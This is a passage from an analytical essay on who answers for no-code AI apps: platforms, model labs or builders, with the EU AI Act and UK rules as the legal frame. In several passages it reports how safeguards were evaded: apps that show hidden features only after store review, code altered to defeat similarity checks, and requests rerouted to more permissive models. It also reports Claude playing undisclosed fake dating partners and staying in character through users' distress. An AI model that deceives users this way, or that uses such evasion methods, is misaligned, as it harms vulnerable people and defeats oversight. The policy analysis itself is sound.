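Another Apple rule bears more directly on who should answer for a generated app. Apple rejects apps made with an app-generation service unless the person or business that provides the content submits them directly. If the tutoring agency used such a service to make an iPhone app, it would have to submit the app itself, and Apple would know whom to contact when something went wrong. If the service instead put all its clients' content inside one app of its own, which Apple allows, the service would answer to Apple.

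### What a check before listing misses

Reviewers check an app at one point in time, so a dishonest developer can make it look harmless during the review. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaches. After each download, the app sent details such as the user's language and location to a server, which determined whether the user saw the innocent version or a tool for making explicit images from people's photographs. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for showing the tool. The network had been publishing apps in Apple's and Google's stores for about a year, sometimes dozens a week.

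On 16 October 2026, Apple added rule 2.5.19, which targets apps that behave differently after review. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple also named AI content creation apps in its rule on material that users make. Those apps must filter material before users post it, handle reports and block abusive users, so Apple is again making the company that runs an app responsible for what people create with it. But Apple acknowledged that it had already banned nudify apps and hidden features. Tsai argues that no wording can fix the problem, because review can't stop developers from deliberately changing an app's behaviour afterwards and Apple can only punish them later.

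OpenAI's plugin review has a similar gap. If the agency offered its essay marker as a plugin, OpenAI would check the tool's description, which would say that it takes an essay and returns a score. The agency could then change how its server calculates the score without changing the description. OpenAI tells builders they don't need to submit this kind of change, and that changes to a server take effect before a scan can find them. An agency that only wanted to make the marker's feedback a little warmer could raise the marks without triggering a new review.

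Reviewers can also miss faults that were there from the start. *Security Vetting Process of Smart-home Assistant Applications* (2020) describes how researchers submitted deliberately insecure voice apps to Amazon and Google. Both companies approved them within two weeks without mentioning security. The researchers removed the apps before anyone else used them. The experiment is old, and two submissions can't establish how often reviewers miss such faults, but they show that approval did not guarantee even basic security.

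Sam is a harder problem because the danger comes from what its instructions leave out. An automated scan can look for an instruction to flirt with children or steal passwords, but it is much less likely to detect that a companion has no guidance for when a girl mentions self-harm on her fourth evening of talking to it. A reviewer who asks Sam about self-harm directly might get a good reply because of the model's training, and never see how it responds after hours of friendly conversation. Longer tests would help, especially for apps aimed at lonely or very young people, but the reviewer would still have to guess what those people will say.

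### Ways around the directory, and the cost of closing them

Many apps never reach a reviewer. OpenAI tells people not to submit a connection to the public directory if they want it only for themselves or their workspace. People can also share a custom GPT by link or publish a website without going through a store. Apple's guidelines recommend the open web to people whose ideas do not suit the App Store.

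In the European Union and Japan, developers can also distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, subject to a narrower check called notarization. As of April 2026, Apple's ban on hidden features applied to those apps, but its ban on pornography did not.

A platform could close some of these routes by reviewing everything that people share, but the teacher would then need a verified identity, a privacy policy and a support address before giving a history quiz to 30 pupils. People with serious commercial plans can do that work more easily than a teacher. If the process is too much work, the teacher may give up or move the quiz to an independent website with fewer protections than ChatGPT or Gemini.

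Reviews can also take a long time. Small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that some of Apple's reviews had stretched from the usual 24 to 48 hours to several weeks, though Google's had not (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). One developer wrote on Apple's forum that they had waited almost a month before Apple rejected their app for "hidden features" and also found that it did too little (*Waited Almost a Month, Only to Get Rejected for “Hidden Features”*). Anonymous complaints and a single forum post are weak evidence about the average wait, but a delay of several weeks matters more to someone who made an app in an evening than to a company with a launch plan.

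A sensible compromise would be to tie checks to an app's reach. The platform knows how many people open an app, so it could leave a teacher's class quiz alone and check it more closely once hundreds of strangers start using it. It could check an app for teenagers in distress sooner, since even a small one can do serious harm. OpenAI already decides individually which plugins to feature, but its stated criteria are usefulness and user satisfaction. It could add a longer safety test to that decision without adding work for the teacher.

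### The platforms' replies

The first reply is that there are too many apps for any company to give each one a week of expert testing. According to Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, attendees at Apple's developers' conference in June 2026 heard that people were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour. Mehrotra (2026) reported in July, in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store*, that submissions had doubled that year.

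Platforms can check many more apps with automated tools than by hand. Hou and colleagues used such tools to look for problems in 786,036 AI apps from six stores and flagged 15,146 for misleading descriptions. They chose the Character.AI apps by searching for harmful terms, so their figures do not show how common such problems are overall. They had the builders' instructions for only about 7% of the apps. A platform such as OpenAI has the instructions for every app in its store, so it could search for misleading descriptions better than outside researchers can.

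Platforms can also say that they keep checking after the initial review. OpenAI scans a published plugin's server daily and holds back new or changed tool descriptions until they pass. It also investigates user reports and can remove a plugin without notice. These checks address some weaknesses of reviewing in advance, although a daily scan of descriptions would still miss the agency's change to its marks. Hosting law in some places also gives platforms more reason to act on reports than to inspect everything beforehand.

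Mistaken removals can hurt honest builders. Apple closed about 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review, on a developer whose termination letter did not identify the app, the date or the specific offence. Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to make these decisions, but reviewers now seem to make them without outside oversight. A platform that can delete someone's work in minutes should at least explain what was wrong and have a different person hear the appeal.

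A platform can monitor only what it can access. VentureBeat noted when submissions opened that a plugin's outside developer is responsible for the data it receives, and OpenAI cannot monitor that developer's server. But if Sam is a custom GPT and a girl tells it that she has stopped eating, OpenAI is the only company that could notice, though it would have to examine a private conversation.

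## The case that the lab is responsible

If Lovable rents the model behind Sam, only the lab that made the model can retrain it to change how it answers a girl who has stopped eating. Lovable can add a filter or take Sam offline, and the cousin can write better instructions, but the lab trained and tested the behaviour they are trying to control. Researchers who tested custom GPTs traced most of the rule-breaking replies to the base model, which strengthens the argument for starting with the lab.

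The lab can also see activity across many small apps at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play about three-quarters of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented characters, who talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio varied the names inside each app's code so that the app stores' similarity checks wouldn't connect the apps. Someone using one app couldn't see the others, but Anthropic could connect them even though the studio had spread its traffic across many throwaway accounts.

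Finally, a fix at the lab can reach every remix. If 40 people have copied Sam, the cousin can correct only one version, but if the lab improves how its model responds to signs of an eating disorder, every copy that uses the model improves, including those whose makers have forgotten about them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company uses the findings of each investigation to improve its policies, product safeguards and classifiers (automated filters that scan requests and replies). According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google uses what it learns from misuse to strengthen both its classifiers and the Gemini model.

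### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this kind of argument its economic form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider," pay for it. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

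These figures are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose 10,000 builders have made companion apps on one lab's model. Without safeguards, the apps do $20 million of harm a year by mishandling people in crisis. For $3 million a year, the lab can run a filter that prevents 90% of the harm. Each builder can run a similar check for $500 a year, but it prevents only 70% of the harm in that builder's app, because an amateur knows less about crises and has fewer conversations to test the check on.

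| Who runs the check | Cost of checking | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| All 10,000 builders | $5 million | $6 million | $11 million |
| Only 6,000 of the builders | $3 million | $11.6 million | $14.6 million |
| The lab | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The lab is the cheapest cost avoider here even if every builder is conscientious, and its advantage grows as people remix. Checking another 1,000 copies would cost their makers $500,000, while the lab would pay for little more than extra computing. But if only 500 such apps existed, they would do about $1 million of harm, and a $3 million filter would cost more than the harm it prevented. The builders could check all 500 for $250,000.

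It matters whom the law holds responsible because the people affected can't all bargain with each other. If they could, then under the Coase theorem they should reach the cheapest solution whoever was liable. The blog post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates this with a steam train that sets fire to a farmer's crops. The cheapest solution might be for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, and a liable railway could pay the farmer to do it. Similarly, the 10,000 builders could each pay the lab $300 for its filter and save $200. But thousands of hobbyists who have never met won't negotiate a joint contract, and nobody would include the girl who is talking to Sam in the bargaining.

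A reader's comment on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* distinguishes mistakes from malice. A designer can guard against mistakes with one change that spares every user from having to be constantly careful. Malice is harder to guard against because a hostile user can look for a way around any safeguard, yet that user could avoid the harm without effort by behaving decently. By this reasoning, the lab is well placed to prevent the cousin's mistake but less well placed to stop the dating studio. But the studio had no intention of behaving decently, and it hid behind resellers of AI access, so the threat of a lawsuit was unlikely to deter it. The lab may still have been the party that could prevent the harm with the least effort, among those willing to act.

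Some legal writers want the law to put this pressure on labs. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on liability and insurance, argues that AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective precautions. It favours liability over detailed rules partly because nobody yet knows which precautions are best. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, applying negligence law to companies that develop and release these models. A court would then ask whether the lab took reasonable care, and could consider how cheaply it might have prevented the harm.

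### What labs do with this position

Google says it limits misuse of Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and closing malicious accounts. Anthropic uses similar tools. It can block a reply as the model produces it, and it may warn customers it suspects of breaking its rules, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. Its investigators also follow up on tips from other companies and on public information.

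All three labs publish reports on the misuse they find. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it started these reports, and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Many cases in the labs' reports involve spies, hackers or propagandists using a chatbot directly, but a few involve apps built on the labs' models.

One of these was a scam that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait". Advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, scam workers and automated replies persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

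The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their business, so OpenAI could see far more than the chatbot's flirting. They asked it for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. At least one asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The workers' messages suggested that the operation had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

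Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Its makers had actually built it from open-source tools and several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. The case supports holding labs responsible, because Google could cut off access to its own models even though Xanthorox's sellers had hidden whose models it used.

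In 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that romance scammers used to write messages to their targets. The dating apps of 2026 were a much larger version of the same business. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, told other labs how their models had been used in the operation, and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded store review.

These reports show that labs can find and disrupt harmful apps, but not how often they succeed, because the labs choose which cases to publish and nobody outside the companies can count the scams the labs missed. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases it had found.

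### How the lab's view narrows

A lab sees the most when people build and use an app inside its own product. It sees less through an API, and nothing when a builder downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own computer.

| How the app uses AI | What the lab can see | What closing the account does |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab's own product | The builder's instructions and the end users' conversations, linked to their accounts | Stops a particular builder or end user |
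| Through an API | Requests and replies under the customer's key, but not the app's screen, advertising or payments | Stops the app until the builder finds another key or model |
| Through a reseller | Requests from many people mixed together | Stops the reseller, whose customers can go elsewhere |
| With an open-weight model on the builder's computers | Nothing | Has no effect on the app |
| Not at all once the code is finished | Only the requests that produced the code, if the builder used the lab's model | Prevents further help, but leaves the app running |

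The dating studio used an API. Anthropic says that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money. This is a little generous to Anthropic, because the instructions also told the characters never to reveal that they were automated. That was a clue, although an honest companion app might give the same instruction and put its disclosure on the screen. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when people disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The lab's problem in those conversations was mainly that its model did not act on the information it had.

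Labs see even less under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store the content of requests. Anthropic found that a research platform using a service with this arrangement was giving virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and then changed the platform so that requests Claude would normally refuse went to more permissive models. A fix to Claude could not affect those requests. OpenAI has also reported that the people it bans increasingly seem to use several AI models, so each lab may see only part of an operation.

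The lab's influence can end once the software is finished. In Mali, a consultant with a single Claude subscription used it to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the system already in use.

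A finished website might never call a model. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified COINBAIT, a set of web pages that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange to steal passwords. It concluded from code samples that someone had built the pages with Lovable. Because Google found this evidence in the finished pages, being a lab gave it no advantage over other security companies.

### Where the builder is the cheaper avoider

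Even a lab that can read every request may not understand what an app is for. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malware called HONESTCUE that sends Gemini a request for a short program that downloads and runs a file. Software installers routinely download and run files, and Google's investigators accept that the request is not malicious by itself. They could recognise its purpose because they had the malware that sent it.

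Under the same economic test, responsibility can therefore fall on someone other than the lab. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI providers are unlikely to be the party that can prevent securities law violations at the lowest cost. A brokerage that uses a general-purpose model has a compliance department and is better placed than the provider to manage the legal risk.

The tutoring agency has a similar advantage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of the 10,000 builders in the earlier example run tools that mark important exams instead of companions. If each spends $200 comparing 20 of the tool's marks with a teacher's, the total is $10,000. The lab would first have to find these 50 tools, and asking every builder what their app is for, at $30 each, would cost $300,000 before anyone had checked a mark. The agency should be responsible for the upward drift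 in its marks, even if the lab should be responsible for how its model responds to a child in crisis.

### Limits that block good uses

A mistake in a central safeguard also affects every app. Suppose a charity trains helpline volunteers with an app in which the model plays a caller who is thinking about suicide. If the lab's filter interrupts with a crisis number every few messages, the volunteers can't practise. In the example of the 10,000 companion apps, the lab's filter saves $9.6 million a year compared with relying on the 6,000 careful builders. If its mistaken interruptions cost legitimate users more than that each year, relying on the builders is the better option.

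Legal liability may encourage this kind of mistake. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, discusses letting people sue AI companies for negligence over false and defamatory output. It warns that the threat of such suits can deter reasonable designs as well as unreasonable ones, because a company may fear that a jury will side with an injured person against a large corporation. A company can remove some risks only by withdrawing valuable features. A lab bears much of the loss when a harmful reply ends in court, but far less of it when the charity gives up on its training app.

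In a harder case from biology, Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to compile an atlas of venom peptides and build a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concludes that in fields where it can't reliably identify a person's intent, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It would instead offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users it trusts.

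Anthropic already lets people apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes could reduce over-blocking for a university laboratory, but they are less likely to help an amateur builder, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

### Privacy and the power to decide what people may build

To find misuse, labs have to examine the activity of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a company's investigators. This made it easy to identify the scammer who asked OpenAI for tax advice, but a lonely teenager also tells Sam such things.

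Making labs more responsible also gives a few companies more control over what everyone else can build. Google bars apps for under-18s from the Gemini API, which rules out both carefully designed history tutors and reckless companion apps. Anthropic applies its published policy to small builders, but it may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The policy also forbids training AI models on Claude's output without permission, which protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. If the law made labs responsible for every app, they would have a good excuse to refuse any project that was risky, unusual or competed with their own products.

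### A minimum that builders can raise but not lower

Defenders of lab responsibility can answer some of these objections by asking the lab only to set a minimum level of protection for every app, which builders could tighten but not loosen. The history teacher could restrict the tutor to the syllabus, and the agency could stop its marking tool from chatting, but neither could switch off the model's response to a child in danger. The lab could maintain that minimum without knowing each app's audience, and builders would add whatever protections their own audience needed.

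Remixing complicates this arrangement because a builder's extra protections can disappear in the next copy, as the teacher's line about the counsellor did. The lab therefore has to include in the minimum any protection too important to lose. But if that includes a crisis message no builder can remove, the charity will need an exception from the lab to train its volunteers. The lab could at least publish its criteria for exceptions, and it should offer reasons and an appeal, as a platform should when it removes an app.

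A lab can also make monitoring less intrusive, for example by having software scan conversations and letting staff read only the ones it flags. The lab could delete the rest after a short period. It probably has to keep some records, because some patterns emerge only over time. Anthropic argues that identifying misuse in biology requires retaining some data.

Builders who dislike one lab's minimum can switch to another lab or to an open-weight model. This limits the labs' power, but it also lets the dating studio avoid the minimum. A minimum would be more effective in the case of the cousin, who deleted one sentence to improve the mood and had no reason to look for a model without safeguards.

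## The case for dividing responsibility by role, and the laws that do so

A minimum set by the lab might help the girl who tells Sam that she has stopped eating, but it would do nothing about the agency's inflated marks. A fourth view is that no single party can keep every app safe, so each should be responsible for what it controls. The lab would be responsible for how its model responds to someone in crisis and for telling builders what the model does badly. The platform would be responsible for what it recommends and for acting on complaints, and the builder for the app's purpose and audience.

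Dividing responsibility by role is attractive because it gives nobody a duty they can't carry out. The cousin can't retrain a model, and a lab that has never heard of an app can't compare 20 of the app's mock-exam marks with a teacher's.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by control and also by what each party contributed to the risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. For Sam, these tests point to different parties. The cousin contributed by deleting the line about the counsellor, the lab probably knows most about how its model handles distress, and the platform could most easily take Sam offline. The paper also proposes that suppliers share responsibility without reducing what the user of the AI already owes, so the lab's responsibility would not lessen the cousin's.

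### How each party can point to the next

Suppose the girl's parents complain. The cousin says the model wrote the message. The lab says it supplied a general-purpose model and the cousin aimed it at lonely teenagers. Lovable says it only hosted the site. All three statements are true, but the parents still don't know who will fix the problem.

Researchers have studied how responsibility is divided along AI supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh for the point that responsibility for a modular AI system falls on many organisations instead of one. Their 2023 paper, *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, describes an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can no longer see who supplies it or who uses its work. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), by David Gray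 Widder and Dawn Nafus, draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers. Many of them thought ethical questions belonged to somebody earlier or later in the chain, because modular software let them work on one part without asking what the whole was for.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began or who could fix it. A regulator may then pursue whichever company it can reach. The paper mentions that the US Federal Communications Commission fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice.

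Better record-keeping would solve only part of this. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suppliers probably withhold some knowledge of risks for commercial reasons, but they may also be unaware of risks they have created. Some risks appear only when two parts are combined. Sam's cheerful instructions may be harmless with one model and dangerous with another that agrees with users more readily, and neither the cousin nor the lab would discover this by examining their own part.

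A rule based only on control also gives companies a reason to control less, because doing so would reduce their responsibility. It would be odd, for example, if OpenAI were less responsible because it stopped registering developers' apps in 2022. The better test is what a company could reasonably have controlled, although a court would find that harder to apply.

Lawmakers can limit the blame-shifting by requiring suppliers to pass on information, or by deciding in advance who takes over a duty when an app changes. They can also let an injured person recover full damages from one party and leave the companies to divide the cost afterwards. The European Union does all three, though not all in the same statute.

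### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most duties on two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that authority means responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the system, and doesn't require technical control. A school that adopts the history tutor is therefore a deployer, even though Google runs the software. The teacher, who works under the school's instructions, is not a separate deployer.

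People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. The Commission reads this exemption as covering even someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. On this reading, reaching a large audience does not end the exemption, but regularly earning money from the activity does. The exemption does not cover providers.

It is unclear whether the cousin is a provider. Strangers use Sam under a name the cousin chose. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current Act, shows that placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. Under the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules, occasional supplies by hobbyists normally fall outside commercial activity. A person can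 also become a provider by putting a system into service, which means supplying it to a deployer or for one's own use, but a teenager who chats with Sam at home isn't a deployer. If the cousin runs Sam as a free hobby, the cousin may therefore be neither provider nor deployer, however many teenagers use it, though charging a subscription fee would probably change that.

This affects the Act's most basic protection for chatbot users. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is already obvious. The European Commission lists AI companions and educational chatbots among the systems covered, and says that a notice children may see must be understandable to them. For a Gem, Google is the provider of the underlying chatbot and can meet the duty inside the Gemini app. On an independent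 website, the lab has supplied only a model, and the duty does not explicitly apply to models. If the cousin isn't a provider either, it is unclear who owes Sam's users the notice.

These guidelines do not bind the courts, and they were not yet in force when the European Commission settled their content in July. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption had to wait until all the translations were ready.

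### When a new purpose makes the builder a provider

The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Somebody further down the chain takes over the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, change one substantially, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The last of these matters most for people who do not code, because they can change an app's purpose by editing a sentence, or even by using the same app for something else.

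AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education is on the high-risk list, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) separate assessments that help someone learn from those that affect a final grade. A tutor that asks questions and comments on the answers is in the first group, so it isn't high-risk. An essay marker is high-risk if it proposes marks for tests that count towards a final evaluation.

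Mock exams fall between the two. The draft gives a similar example, a learning assistant that reports on a pupil's progress after each unit, and the teacher later uses the reports to help decide grades. The Commission would class that assistant as high-risk, even though it also gives ordinary feedback. By the same reasoning, the agency's tool would probably become high-risk once the agency offered it for mock exams that a school uses to predict grades. It would not be high-risk if pupils only practised with it at home.

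The agency would then have all of a provider's duties. It would have to manage the tool's risks, prepare technical documentation, make human oversight possible, assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. These duties are a heavy burden for a small business that has only found a new use for its essay marker. But the agency is the party that knows about the new use, and such knowledge was the main argument for holding builders responsible.

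Schools that use such a tool themselves are deployers. They must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs they control for at least six months, tell pupils that the system helps make decisions about them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A school that only receives a list of marks might avoid these duties. Under the Commission's transparency guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in how the agency uses AI. By analogy, a school that pays an agency for marking and never asks how it is done could have fewer duties than one that supervises the tool carefully.

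Sam is not high-risk, because the list doesn't include companions. The Act does ban AI that exploits people's age or other vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but a companion that handles distress badly would rarely meet that test. The law therefore requires much more paperwork for a tool that marks mock exams than for a companion for lonely 15-year-olds.

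Labs' own chatbots may also count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a company presents a system as useful for almost anything, its purpose includes the high-risk uses too. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing suggests them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many companies advertise general-purpose AI for work such as recruitment, a high-risk use, and may therefore struggle to avoid the classification. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a lab could not rely on its contract to pass the whole duty to the agency.

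### What a lab must pass on, and when a modifier becomes a lab

When a builder takes over as provider of a high-risk system, the original provider is no longer responsible for that version but must help the new provider. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text, which includes the 2026 amendments, this help must include, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The agency could then ask whether the system tends to favour some styles of writing, instead of having to discover this from pupils' marks.

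The original provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic do not obviously rule this out, since both allow some high-stakes uses if a qualified person reviews the result. A lab that wanted to avoid helping could write a stricter policy, and builders who meant to follow the rules would then lose both the help and the permission to build high-risk systems.

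Companies that supply a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on what information and technical access they will give. This would apply to both Lovable and the lab behind the agency's website. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. It also allows the EU's AI Office to publish template contract terms, which could matter more than the right to an agreement because a small agency is unlikely to negotiate individual terms with a large lab.

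Article 53 separately requires labs to give companies that build AI systems on their general-purpose models enough information to understand what those models can and cannot do, whether or not the finished app is high-risk. But none of these duties requires one amateur to explain an app to the next. In the tutor example, the Act did not require the teacher to tell the cousin why the tutor mentioned the school counsellor.

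A builder who changes a model could in theory become the provider of a new model and take on a lab's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a high threshold for this. The change must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a lab used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵. Retraining that model on ten million words would take about 10¹⁹, roughly a million times less, and writing instructions for a Gem involves no training at all.

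So practically no one who builds apps without code will become responsible for a model in this way, but a builder can still become the provider of a *system*. The agency does so when it offers, under its own name, a website that runs on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine labs over their models since August 2026.

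It is less clear whether a system counts as new when the only change is a page of instructions. The Commission's example of a modified system involves new training data. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, says in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real value chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. Its paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain and on substantial changes, which will matter a great deal to remixers.

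### Which rules apply now

In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Labs' duties for new general-purpose models |
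| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; the Commission's power to fine labs over their models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans covering AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent; machine-readable marking for content from generators already on the market before August |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Labs' duties for models released before August 2025 |
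| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those in education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the delay did not apply to the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

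The agency therefore has almost a year before Article 25 has any practical effect on its marking tool. It may have longer, because systems already on the market have a grace period. The Omnibus clarified the scope of that period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The high-risk rules generally apply to such a system only after a significant change in its design. That could give the agency a reason to launch early and then leave the tool unchanged, even if an improvement would make its marks fairer.

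### Who pays when an app injures someone in the EU

The AI Act mainly sets rules for companies on preventing harm. Other laws cover compensation, and the EU is about to replace an important one, the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The new directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the old directive did.

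An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Defective broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Because an injured person is unlikely to know how a lab trained its model, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if a company refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

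The directive is well suited to the dispute among the cousin, Lovable and the lab. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them. A business cannot reduce what it owes the victim by relying on a contract or showing that an outsider contributed to the harm.

Remixers can also become liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The agency could therefore be liable for a paid companion it made from Sam. The cousin would probably not be liable for the free version, because the directive, like the AI Act, depends on commercial supply. The girl's parents would then be left with a claim against the lab, and perhaps Lovable, if they could show that the company's own software was defective.

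A company that makes a defective component is not liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product, so the lab could argue that its model was safe enough until the cousin told it to keep every conversation cheerful. The parents could answer that a model sold for building chatbots should recognise a child in danger whatever tone the builder asks for. The outcome would depend partly on whether a model's safeguards normally hold under such instructions, which experiments could test.

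The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. It does not cover a lost university place, so a pupil whose essay received the wrong mark would have to rely on contract law, negligence, or rules on discrimination and data protection.

### What hosts owe in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content and acts quickly once it does. No authority may require a host to monitor everything it stores. In return, hosts must let people report illegal content and must explain decisions to remove material. Larger online platforms that children can use must also take proportionate measures to protect children's privacy and safety.

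The AI Act leaves these protections as they are. Under the Commission's guidelines, hosts that only pass on other people's AI-generated content are not deployers. But an app store may do more, because it makes the AI system itself available. If that makes the store a "distributor", then from December 2027 it would have to check that a high-risk app carries the required safety mark and documents, and stop offering the app if it had reason to think the app broke the rules.

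The hosting rules fit Sam badly. They concern illegal content, and neither friendly instructions nor the lack of a line about a counsellor is illegal in itself. A parent could report Sam as dangerous without identifying anything that Lovable had a legal duty to remove. The protection also covers only information that users supply. OpenAI could claim it for a custom GPT's instructions, but less easily for the replies its own model writes.

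The UK places more of the duty on platforms. In an open letter in November 2024, the communications regulator Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act covers services that let people create chatbots and make them available to other users, in the same way as it covers social networks. Whatever those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. The platform must assess the risk of illegal content and deal with it. If children are likely to use the service, the platform must also protect them from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

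Under this reading, Google and OpenAI have duties for what shared Gems and custom GPTs write, and the hobbyist who made the chatbot does not. But the result could change if the cousin moved Sam to an independent website. Ofcom has said the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. Sam's website could meet all three conditions. In February 2026, the government announced it would extend the duties on illegal content to chatbots the Act didn't cover.

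### The United States

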